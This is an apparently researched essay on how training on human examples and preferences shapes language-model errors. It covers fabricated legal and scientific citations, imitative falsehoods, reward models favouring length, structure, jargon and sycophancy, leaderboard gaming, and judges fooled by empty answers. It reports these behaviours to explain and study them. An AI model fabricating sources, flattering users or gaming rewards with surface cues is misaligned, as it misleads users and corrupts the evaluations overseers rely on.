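Suppose a model half remembers a case and gets each of the five parts of its citation right 60% of the time, independently of the others. All five will be right only about 8% of the time. The other citations will look just as good but refer to no case or to a different one. Fine-tuning can make this worse. Gudibande and colleagues support the view that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess. If an expert's answer cites a case the model has never met, the model may learn only that a citation belongs there.

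Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts the best-known incident, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such incidents. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his count at 712 decisions in late December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but the format has also fooled professionals. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

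The rate may now be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The database generally includes only material that a court noticed and discussed, so it can't show how much went unnoticed. It also lists subtler errors that checking whether a case exists won't catch, such as false quotations from real cases and real cases that don't support the point.

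Scientific references have the same weakness. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 cited works that don't exist. These fake references were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI help. They also disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, as one would expect if models fill in names that often appeared as authors in their training data. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fake references, even though looking one up is easy.

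### When resemblance is the target

Sometimes the user does want resemblance. Someone who asks for a pastiche of a favourite author wants the author's manner and doesn't mind that the events are invented. Copying style can also be most of what is needed to get the right tone. When Gudibande and colleagues' models imitated ChatGPT, they also learned to decline offensive requests as it does, and their output became less toxic.

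A measure of resemblance is itself only a proxy for resemblance. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six recent models to write product reviews in the style of 100 individual reviewers, given samples of their writing. They measured the distance between each imitation and the original using software that places texts closer together when their styles are alike. Two reviews by the same person were typically 0.20 apart and two by different people 0.37, so they counted anything under about 0.26 as a success. Most models had difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do best, but it got its good score by reusing whole phrases and sentences from the samples, far more than human reviewers repeat themselves.

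### When the examples are wrong

A model that invents a citation has failed to imitate the lawyers whose briefs it learned from, since they mostly cited real cases. A model can also give false answers by imitating people accurately. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely to occur in the text the model learned from. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception.

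One question was "What happens if you smash a mirror?" A small version of GPT-3 answered, accurately but unhelpfully, that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest version said you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model in the study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In most model families, the larger models were less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

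Lin and colleagues had chosen some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the larger models might have failed only because of odd phrasing. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the trivia. Another family of models, not used to choose the questions, also became less truthful with size on the original questions. The larger models had therefore probably learned the misconceptions better.

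These models dated from 2019 to 2021 and had mostly just learned to predict text, so their scores are not evidence about current systems. Even then, telling GPT-3 to be truthful helped. The distinction between errors from imperfect imitation and imitative falsehoods still matters for choosing a remedy. More data and a larger model should reduce the former but can increase the latter, unless someone also changes the examples or the reward. Expert examples would remove the false claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, but not the mistakes that experts share.

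## Length, formatting and tone as cues that raters reward

Raters can't always check the substance of an answer, so they also rely on surface cues, such as length, layout or a confident tone, as signs of quality. These cues become less reliable when writers use them deliberately to get better ratings. Testing companies had this problem long before chatbots, when they began grading essays by computer.

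### Nonsense essays with top marks

Ellis Page, who developed automated essay grading in the 1960s, knew that a computer couldn't tell whether a student had chosen words aptly. But it could count words missing from a list of common ones, and Page hoped that students with better diction would use more of them. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, argues that the method had hardly changed fifty years later. E-rater, the Educational Testing Service's (ETS) grading program, measured vocabulary by word length and rarity, and development and organization by the number and average length of paragraphs. It then added up these measurements, weighted to best reproduce the scores human readers had given to a large collection of essays.

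In 2014 Perelman and three students wrote a program that turns a few keywords into pages of nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay included the line "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 were 950 to 999 words long, just under the limit. Perelman compares the measurements made by e-rater, ETS's scoring program, to full bookshelves in a house, which are good evidence that the owner reads, although anyone can buy books by the foot.

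In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 nonsense essays with the Babel generator, and ETS's e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. Correct spelling, varied sentences, transition words and advanced vocabulary each raised the score, and the program did not check whether a real student would combine them in this way. A detector based on the combination separated nonsense from real essays perfectly in a test. It flagged fewer than 100 of about 435,000 other real essays, and human readers had given nearly all of the flagged essays the lowest scores.

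Perelman objects that no student could run a nonsense generator in an exam room. But students can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, which the detector would probably miss. It is less clear how much this would raise their scores. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones, and 80% to 90% of the essays got the same score. In high-stakes exams, ETS also sends an essay to another human reader if e-rater's score is far from the first reader's.

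### From a rater's preference to a model's habit

People's comparisons record what raters chose but not why, so a reward model has to infer which features mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university whose name comes early in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry model instead treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason for the choice, so it can reward a cue such as length when raters valued the substance that came with it.

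Training then multiplies the effect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that credits the structure for all of this adds a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to any structured answer. Let *λ* be the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If structured and plain answers are otherwise equally good, training that reaches its optimum changes the odds of a structured answer as follows:

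$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\text{bonus}/\lambda}$$

Suppose the original model structured 20% of its answers, which is odds of 1 to 4. At the optimum, it structures 47% of them with a *λ* of 0.5, 98% with 0.12, and practically all of them with 0.04. So a preference that appeared in two thirds of comparisons can lead the model to structure nearly every answer. A real reward model doesn't score structure in isolation, and real training generally stops short of the optimum, but it still pushes the model toward more structure.

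### Length

The two lower values of *λ* come from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons: human judgments of long answers to questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack Exchange), and dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply (RLCD). They then grouped the answers by length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group.

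The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length, with full marks for reaching a set target. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before training.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after ordinary training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
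| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three. The judges may have preferred longer answers, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight drafts from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those drafts were longer than the answers of the model trained on length. The researchers guess that the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour rules out mere repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to write longer answers. If so, rewarding a crude cue like length did improve the answers somewhat.

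The preference for length came mainly from the reward models. The reward model for WebGPT predicted raters' choices correctly 61.5% of the time. A new one, trained on data balanced so that longer answers had no advantage, was correct only 52.6% of the time, close to chance. This suggests that the first model had mostly learned to favor longer answers.

Reward models have improved since 2023, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found a length bias in every one it tested. Some models that developers had trained to resist verbosity instead favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as further cues. Rubrics can also favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that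 reward an answer for including something, and longer answers met more of these criteria.

### What the comparisons contain

Researchers usually decide in advance which cues to look for, but *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a method that finds them automatically. A small network learned to describe the difference between any two answers using a few of 32 features, and a language model put each feature into words. The team then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was equal, using seven sets of comparisons and leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer.

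In votes from the public leaderboard now called Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 percentage points. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that raters favoured wordier and more structured answers in all three datasets it compared.

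Preferences about tone vary much more between datasets. Flippant jokes helped answers on Reddit and Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but informality hurt answers more than any other trait in the PRISM dataset. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model's tone may depend on how much of each they use.

A dataset can also penalize something that its raters don't mind. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A reward model might still learn to penalize it when someone asks about it. The researchers can't be sure that any of these features caused the raters'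 choices.

### How far reward models depart from people

To test whether reward models exaggerate patterns in their data, Bharadwaj and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differed in only one cue. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add the cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that both answers would carry any other traces of rewriting.

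The team made 100 pairs for each of five cues and had three people judge every pair. It compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Cue | What the rewrite added | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Redundant phrases | Poor, especially for AI judges |
| Structure | A list format | Good for reward models, which disagreed with people about 15% of the time |
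| Jargon | Unneeded technical terms | Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time |
| Sycophancy | Praise for the user's question or opinion | AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, people about 50% |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time |

Overall, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. When the content stayed the same, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the cues (−0.12 on average), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively with them (0.36).

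The training data partly explains this. Answers with jargon had won 54.4% of comparisons against answers without it. This small advantage may have come from experts using technical terms where they belonged, but the reward models learned from it to prefer jargon in general. Their preference for structure was mostly one that people share. The test is limited because all four reward models learned from the same dataset, and because a cue may be easier to notice in an artificial pair than in ordinary answers.

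### Votes on Arena

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) lets anyone type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. In 2024 its organizers wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, when many people's experience suggested the opposite.

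Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. Each model keeps a strength *β*, but the result of a vote now also depends on how the two answers differ in style, *z*, and on how much voters care about that difference, *γ*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

For length, *z* depends on the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' combined tokens. A 20-token gap therefore matters much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The full version has separate terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. The regression can separate the effect of style from the model's strength because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one.

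Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.405. If A's longer answers contribute 0.3, the difference in strength contributes the remaining 0.105. With answers of equal length, A would win about 53% of the time.

When the rankings controlled for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on difficult prompts.

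A second analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone and emoji in April 2025. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. When the regression controlled for all the factors together, the coefficient for length was about eight times the one for headers, the next largest formatting cue. Emoji made almost no difference.

That seems to conflict with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for formatting in the same kind of votes. But they treated headings, lists and bold text as a single feature and left out mathematics and coding questions, where layout presumably matters less.

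### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Voters had seen a different version from the one the public could download. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta acknowledged entering an "experimental chat version". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, which showed it writing long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

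Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed the uneven quality people saw on early problems with the services running the models. That doesn't explain why Meta entered a different version.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting alone can't explain a drop to 32nd. Tone probably contributed, since the experimental version also fell when LMArena controlled for sentiment. The two versions may have differed in substance too. The Decoder cautions that the scores are often very close, so a small difference in score can lower a model's rank by many places.

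Selection also played a role. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the release, and that Arena let some companies do this and publish only the score they liked. Luck alone can then raise the published score. If 27 equally good variants each have a random error of about 10 points in their scores, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the variants differ in style, the same procedure also picks whichever style voters like most, even if no model is trained on the votes. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

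### Answers with nothing in them

AI judges can reward cues with no substance behind them. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), researchers submitted the same text as the answer to every question on a popular automatic benchmark. The text won most of its comparisons, though people would have rejected it every time. The researchers had written it to fool the judge, so the result is weak evidence of how judges score ordinary answers.

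*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is more worrying for training. It studies judges that are given the correct answer and only need to decide whether a response matches it. The judges still approved superficial text that contained no answer, and larger judges weren't consistently harder to fool. A model that happened on such text during reinforcement learning would get the reward without solving the problem. Adding examples of empty answers to a judge's training data substantially reduced these errors.

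### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a rewarded cue became a habit. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and staff didn't pursue them for some months.

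The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for an enthusiastic mentor who used playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

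The company then compared answers to the same problems from its reinforcement learning runs, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher, though nobody had asked for them. The reward was a proxy for playfulness, and creature metaphors were evidently a reliable sign of it.

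OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. One reason is that the same network generates text for every personality, so what it learns in one setting can carry over to others. OpenAI also fine-tunes its models on their own output, so once some of those examples contained goblins, the next round of training reinforced the habit directly, without any personality instructions. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

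OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. This is consistent with reused examples carrying the habit forward, although OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates this explanation from direct carry-over within the network.

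Mentions of goblins are easy to detect because anyone can search for the word. The same process could spread a habit of sounding a little too certain, which nobody could find with a word search.

### A recognizable way of writing

Many readers feel they can recognize AI writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style comes from learning to predict text or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They had models, both before and after that later training, continue the openings of human-written essays, stories, news articles, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations about as long as the human ones.

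Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors tested, flagged 9.2% of the continuations by the original models and 98.5% of those by the finished assistants. Part of the gap came from the prompt format, because assistants are designed to respond to chat prompts. With identical prompts, Pangram still flagged continuations by three assistants 31 to 90 percentage points more often than those by their original models.

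The researchers then looked for the style inside the networks. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over 25 examples for each of the two versions of a model, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. As the assistant wrote, they removed the part of its internal state that lay along that direction. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of 11 models. Removing random directions from four of the models had almost no effect. The method barely worked on the assistants Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, so the style isn't always this easy to locate.

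The edited text was also somewhat worse. According to an AI judge, it lost roughly half of the fluency that the later training had added and a quarter of the relevance. In a small check, human readers agreed with the judge about which versions were better. So some of what makes the writing recognizable also makes it good, at least along this one direction. The experiment can't show how much of the style comes from raters' preferences, because the later training also includes example answers, safety rules and formatting conventions.

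### When style is part of quality

One reasonable objection to controlling for style is that style is part of quality. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may contain the detail that someone needed. Li and colleagues concede that a written-out explanation can make an answer both longer and more accurate, in which case controlling for length takes away credit that the model deserves. The style-controlled ranking is useful to people who don't care about presentation, but it isn't necessarily more correct than the uncontrolled one.

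One way to test whether people want a cue for its own sake is to hold the content constant, as Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to do. People still want lists under this test, but mostly don't want padding, jargon or vagueness. They also reject the usual cues when they have a reason to. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test for reward models from Arena votes in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting.

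Some cues that raters reward imply something about an answer's content. A bulleted list implies very little, but technical vocabulary suggests expertise, and a confident tone suggests that the answer is probably right. If the answer is wrong, the confidence is a defect, even if the rater enjoyed it. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 points less likely to win. A reward model that learns from this may penalize honest admissions of ignorance as well as needless evasions.

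Some legitimate preferences are shared by most people but not all. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, but a model trained on everyone's votes will still give them lists. The team's predictions became slightly more accurate when adjusted only to each rater's taste in layout. Letting people choose their layout is also much less risky than tailoring answers to their politics.

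Other problems appear only with repetition. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming, and a rater who preferred that answer might have been right. But raters judge one pair of answers at a time, while a regular user reads hundreds from the same model, so votes on single pairs cannot reflect how tiresome the joke has become.

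## What perceived coherence is evidence of

A rater who ignores an answer's length and layout may still reward it for seeming to make sense. "Coherent" can mean several things, and most of them have no necessary connection with truth, even though perceived coherence seems like a safer basis for training than formatting because it is more closely tied to the content.

### Four meanings of coherence

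Fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. A text is internally consistent if it doesn't contradict itself, and plausible if it fits what the reader already believes. The feeling of understanding is the reader's sense of seeing how things fit together. The four usually occur together, but each can occur alone, as these invented examples show.

| Quality | An example with only this quality |
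|---|---|
| Fluency | "The shop never opens. It opens at nine." |
| Internal consistency | "There is no whale that fails to be other than a non-reptile", which means that all whales are reptiles |
| Plausibility | A garbled report that costs have risen, as its reader expected, with figures that contradict each other and no explanation |
| Feeling of understanding | A dense conspiracy tract that contradicts itself and clashes with its reader's other beliefs, but gives a sudden sense that everything fits |

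If an answer contradicts itself, at least part of it is false, but a consistent answer can still be entirely false. The other three qualities depend on the reader as well as the text, so an expert and a beginner may disagree about whether an answer has them.

### Agreement among witnesses

Philosophers have a serious argument for treating coherence as a sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the argument's modern form to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each could have told many false stories, so they would be very unlikely to all tell the same one by chance. The best explanation of their agreement is that the story is true.

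*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* imagines a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the real culprit 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If Smith is innocent, a witness will name Smith only 0.6/9 of the time, or about 7%. When *n* independent witnesses all name Smith, the probability that Smith did it is

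$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4^n}{0.1 \times 0.4^n + 0.9 \times (0.6/9)^n}$$

The probability that the answer is correct is 40% with one witness, 80% when two agree and 96% when three agree, even though each witness is wrong more often than right. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) points out that sometimes all we have to go on is how well the reports of doubtful sources agree.

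The calculation requires the witnesses to be independent. If two of them just repeat what the third told them, the probability stays at 40%. Each witness's testimony must also be evidence on its own. Witnesses who name suspects at random will name Smith 10% of the time whether or not Smith is guilty, so the probability stays at 10% however many of them agree.

The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent reports could make a story credible even if no single report was credible on its own. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later published proofs that it can't. Huemer has since rejected his own proof because he now defines independence and individual credibility differently. Under his new definitions, agreement can make such reports credible, but it isn't guaranteed to.

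### More coherent but less likely to be true

Lewis's witnesses all say the same thing, but separate reports usually make different claims that fit together more or less well. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that no measure of coherence can guarantee that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. They first published this result in a 2003 book.

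Bovens and Hartmann's proof assumes favourable conditions. The witnesses are independent, equally reliable and better than chance, and the sets of claims being compared were equally likely to be wholly true before the witnesses reported. The proof also assumes that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and that any two sets can be ranked by it.

Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that none of three claims is false, *a*₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let *x* be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. Once all three witnesses have reported,

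$$P(\text{all true}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}$$

In their example, shown in the table, the good witnesses are ten times as likely to report a true claim as a false one (*x* = 0.1), and the poor ones are twice as likely (*x* = 0.5).

| | Prior chance that 0, 1, 2 or 3 claims are false | All true, good witnesses | All true, poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5%, 30%, 10%, 55% | 61% | 17% |
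| Set B | 5%, 20%, 70%, 5% | 65% | 15% |

Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in set A. Poor witnesses often make two mistakes, which is a bigger problem for set B. So B is more likely to be true when the witnesses are good, and A is more likely to be true when they are poor. Whichever set we call more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of witness reliability.

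Olsson reached a similar conclusion in 2005 with a different proof. He considers two witnesses who give the same report and whose agreement also changes how reliable we should think they are. He holds constant the initial probability that they are reliable but lets the prior probability of the report vary. Then no measure that gives different degrees of coherence to different cases can guarantee that more coherence means a higher probability of truth.

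Some philosophers accept these proofs but deny that they make coherence useless. Olsson's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Others dispute the proofs' assumptions, especially about what to hold constant. Olsson replies that holding enough constant makes coherence a guide to truth by definition. Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence, since it may make no sense to call either one more coherent. Hartmann has since defended coherence in *Why Coherence Matters* (2023), where he and Trpin propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when we lack more direct evidence.

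Coherence among independent sources is a useful but fallible sign of truth. Coherence within a chatbot's answer is much weaker evidence because all of its claims come from the same source. Bovens and Hartmann remark that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

A language model generates each word based on all the words before it, so a later paragraph will usually agree with an earlier one whether or not the earlier one is true. Suppose an answer's opening claim has a 40% chance of being true, and the next paragraph fits the claim 98% of the time if the claim is true and 95% of the time if it is false. A fitting paragraph then raises the probability that the claim is true from 40% to only about 41%. With the independent witnesses, one more agreeing report raised the probability to 80%.

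Asking the model again in a new conversation is a better check, because the new answer can't copy the old one. But a misconception the model learned in training can appear in both answers. If the answer cites separate documents, a reader who opens them has several sources, and agreement among them is stronger evidence.

### Linda the bank teller

Plausibility can mislead even when a story contains no contradiction and its author isn't trying to deceive. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken single woman of 31 who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people find the second more likely.

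Imagine 1,000 women who fit the description. Suppose 20 of them are bank tellers, and 18 of those 20 are active feminists. Then

$$P(\text{teller and feminist}) = P(\text{teller}) \times P(\text{feminist if teller}) = 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.018$$

Suppose the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 2%, and the chance that she is both a bank teller and a feminist is 1.8%. The second number can never be higher than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The extra detail makes the story fit Linda better, but it also gives the story another way to be false.

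*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) describes a companion problem about a dull man called Bill. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, 87% of people thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who played jazz for a hobby than to play jazz for a hobby. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by how well a description matches their idea of the person.

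People may rank the feminist bank teller as more likely because they take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by showing each person only one of the two descriptions, along with some others. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reports that people still ranked the feminist bank teller as more likely, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the plain bank teller, where 1 is the most likely. Leung, Wong and colleagues also found the effect for Linda in a preregistered replication with 1,032 people, but not for another character, James.

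The conjunction fallacy is far from inevitable. Marshall and Meins cite a study in which only 22% of participants committed it when asked how many people out of 100 would fit each description. In their own experiment, adults made fewer such errors on questions about people when they had to think aloud. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments reduced the error and discussing the question in groups of three reduced it greatly.

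Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their laptop is slow. "The disk is failing" might have a 30% chance of being right. "The disk is failing because the laptop overheated after dust blocked the fan" adds two claims. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the claims it depends on, the whole explanation has about a 15% chance of being right. Yet it may well seem more convincing, because it tells a complete story. A rater who rewards plausibility will tend to select answers whose details fit together, whether or not the model has any evidence for them.

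A rater who rewards perceived coherence also rewards answers that people expect. Suppose the rater's expectations are correct on 90 questions out of 100. Rewarding the expected answer would then look like good performance in an accuracy check, but it would be wrong on the ten questions where the rater had most to learn. Adding more raters won't fix this if they share the same expectations, because their judgments aren't independent.

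Detail can be a good sign. A specific answer is more useful if it is true, and someone who can supply details may know more than someone who can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one source who says that Tweety is a bird and another who says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit badly together until a third source says that Tweety is a penguin. If we ignore the sources, the three claims are less likely to all be true than the first two are. But the third report is also new evidence, and Bovens and Olsson showed that a larger, more coherent set of reports can be more probable once we account for this. This reasoning doesn't apply when one model makes all three claims, because the third claim doesn't come from another source.

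### Clarity as a reason to stop thinking

People rarely check everything they read, so they need some way to decide when they have thought enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests that one signal they use is the feeling of understanding, which he calls the sense of clarity. On his account, people keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once the matter feels clear.

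If people stop examining an idea once they feel they understand it, anyone who can produce that feeling without the understanding can get them to stop before they find the flaws. According to Nguyen, people who understand something can easily sort new cases into categories, see connections, produce explanations and explain the subject to others, so a system of ideas that makes all this feel easy will seem clear. Someone imitating understanding also has an advantage over an honest writer, who can use only the explanations that fit the facts.

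One of Nguyen's two main examples is conspiracy theories, which explain almost any event, including criticism of the theory, as the work of the same enemy. The other is institutional scores. At a university where he once worked, the results of a multiple-choice test counted towards "Critical Thinking", then towards the department's goals, and finally towards the university's "Core Values". The connections were easy to follow and gave him a sense of achievement, but they didn't show that students had learned to think.

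Nguyen calls the idea that clarity ends inquiry a supposition. He argues that it would explain many observations about conspiracy theories and scores, but that this makes it only "a plausible hypothesis" that needs more empirical work. That seems right, because both examples have other explanations. People may trust numbers because they seem scientific, or accept conspiracy theories because they like feeling that they know better than others. The reading experiments he cites mostly show that people are more likely to believe what they find easy to read, not that they stop checking sooner. A direct test would make an explanation clearer without changing its content, then measure how long people keep looking for mistakes.

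*The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) develops the stronger hypothesis that a clear impression can sometimes compel belief even when the person has evidence against it. If so, showing people the missing evidence might not be enough.

The imitator's advantage doesn't depend on either hypothesis. The clearest possible answer must be at least as clear as the clearest accurate one, because accurate answers are only some of the possible answers. If training selects for clarity alone, the resulting answers will be accurate only to the extent that the clearest answers happen to be. Nguyen says that a system can come to exploit people's sense of clarity by accident, for instance if institutions keep copying a particular score because people find it appealing. Training on raters' impressions could have a similar effect.

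Nguyen recommends being suspicious of ideas that seem too satisfying, much as people have learned to distrust food that is a little too delicious. This might help readers decide what to check, but it would be a poor rule for raters. Good explanations are also clear and satisfying, so marking answers down for these qualities would penalize good explanations along with those that only imitate them.

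### Fluency and repetition

Psychologists have studied fluency more than the other forms of perceived coherence. Nguyen cites experiments in which people were more likely to believe a statement when the font was more legible. The largest body of evidence concerns repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

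*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a mix of those statements and new ones. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. After a correction for this, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.07. If ratings followed a bell curve, that would move an average statement to about the 64th percentile.

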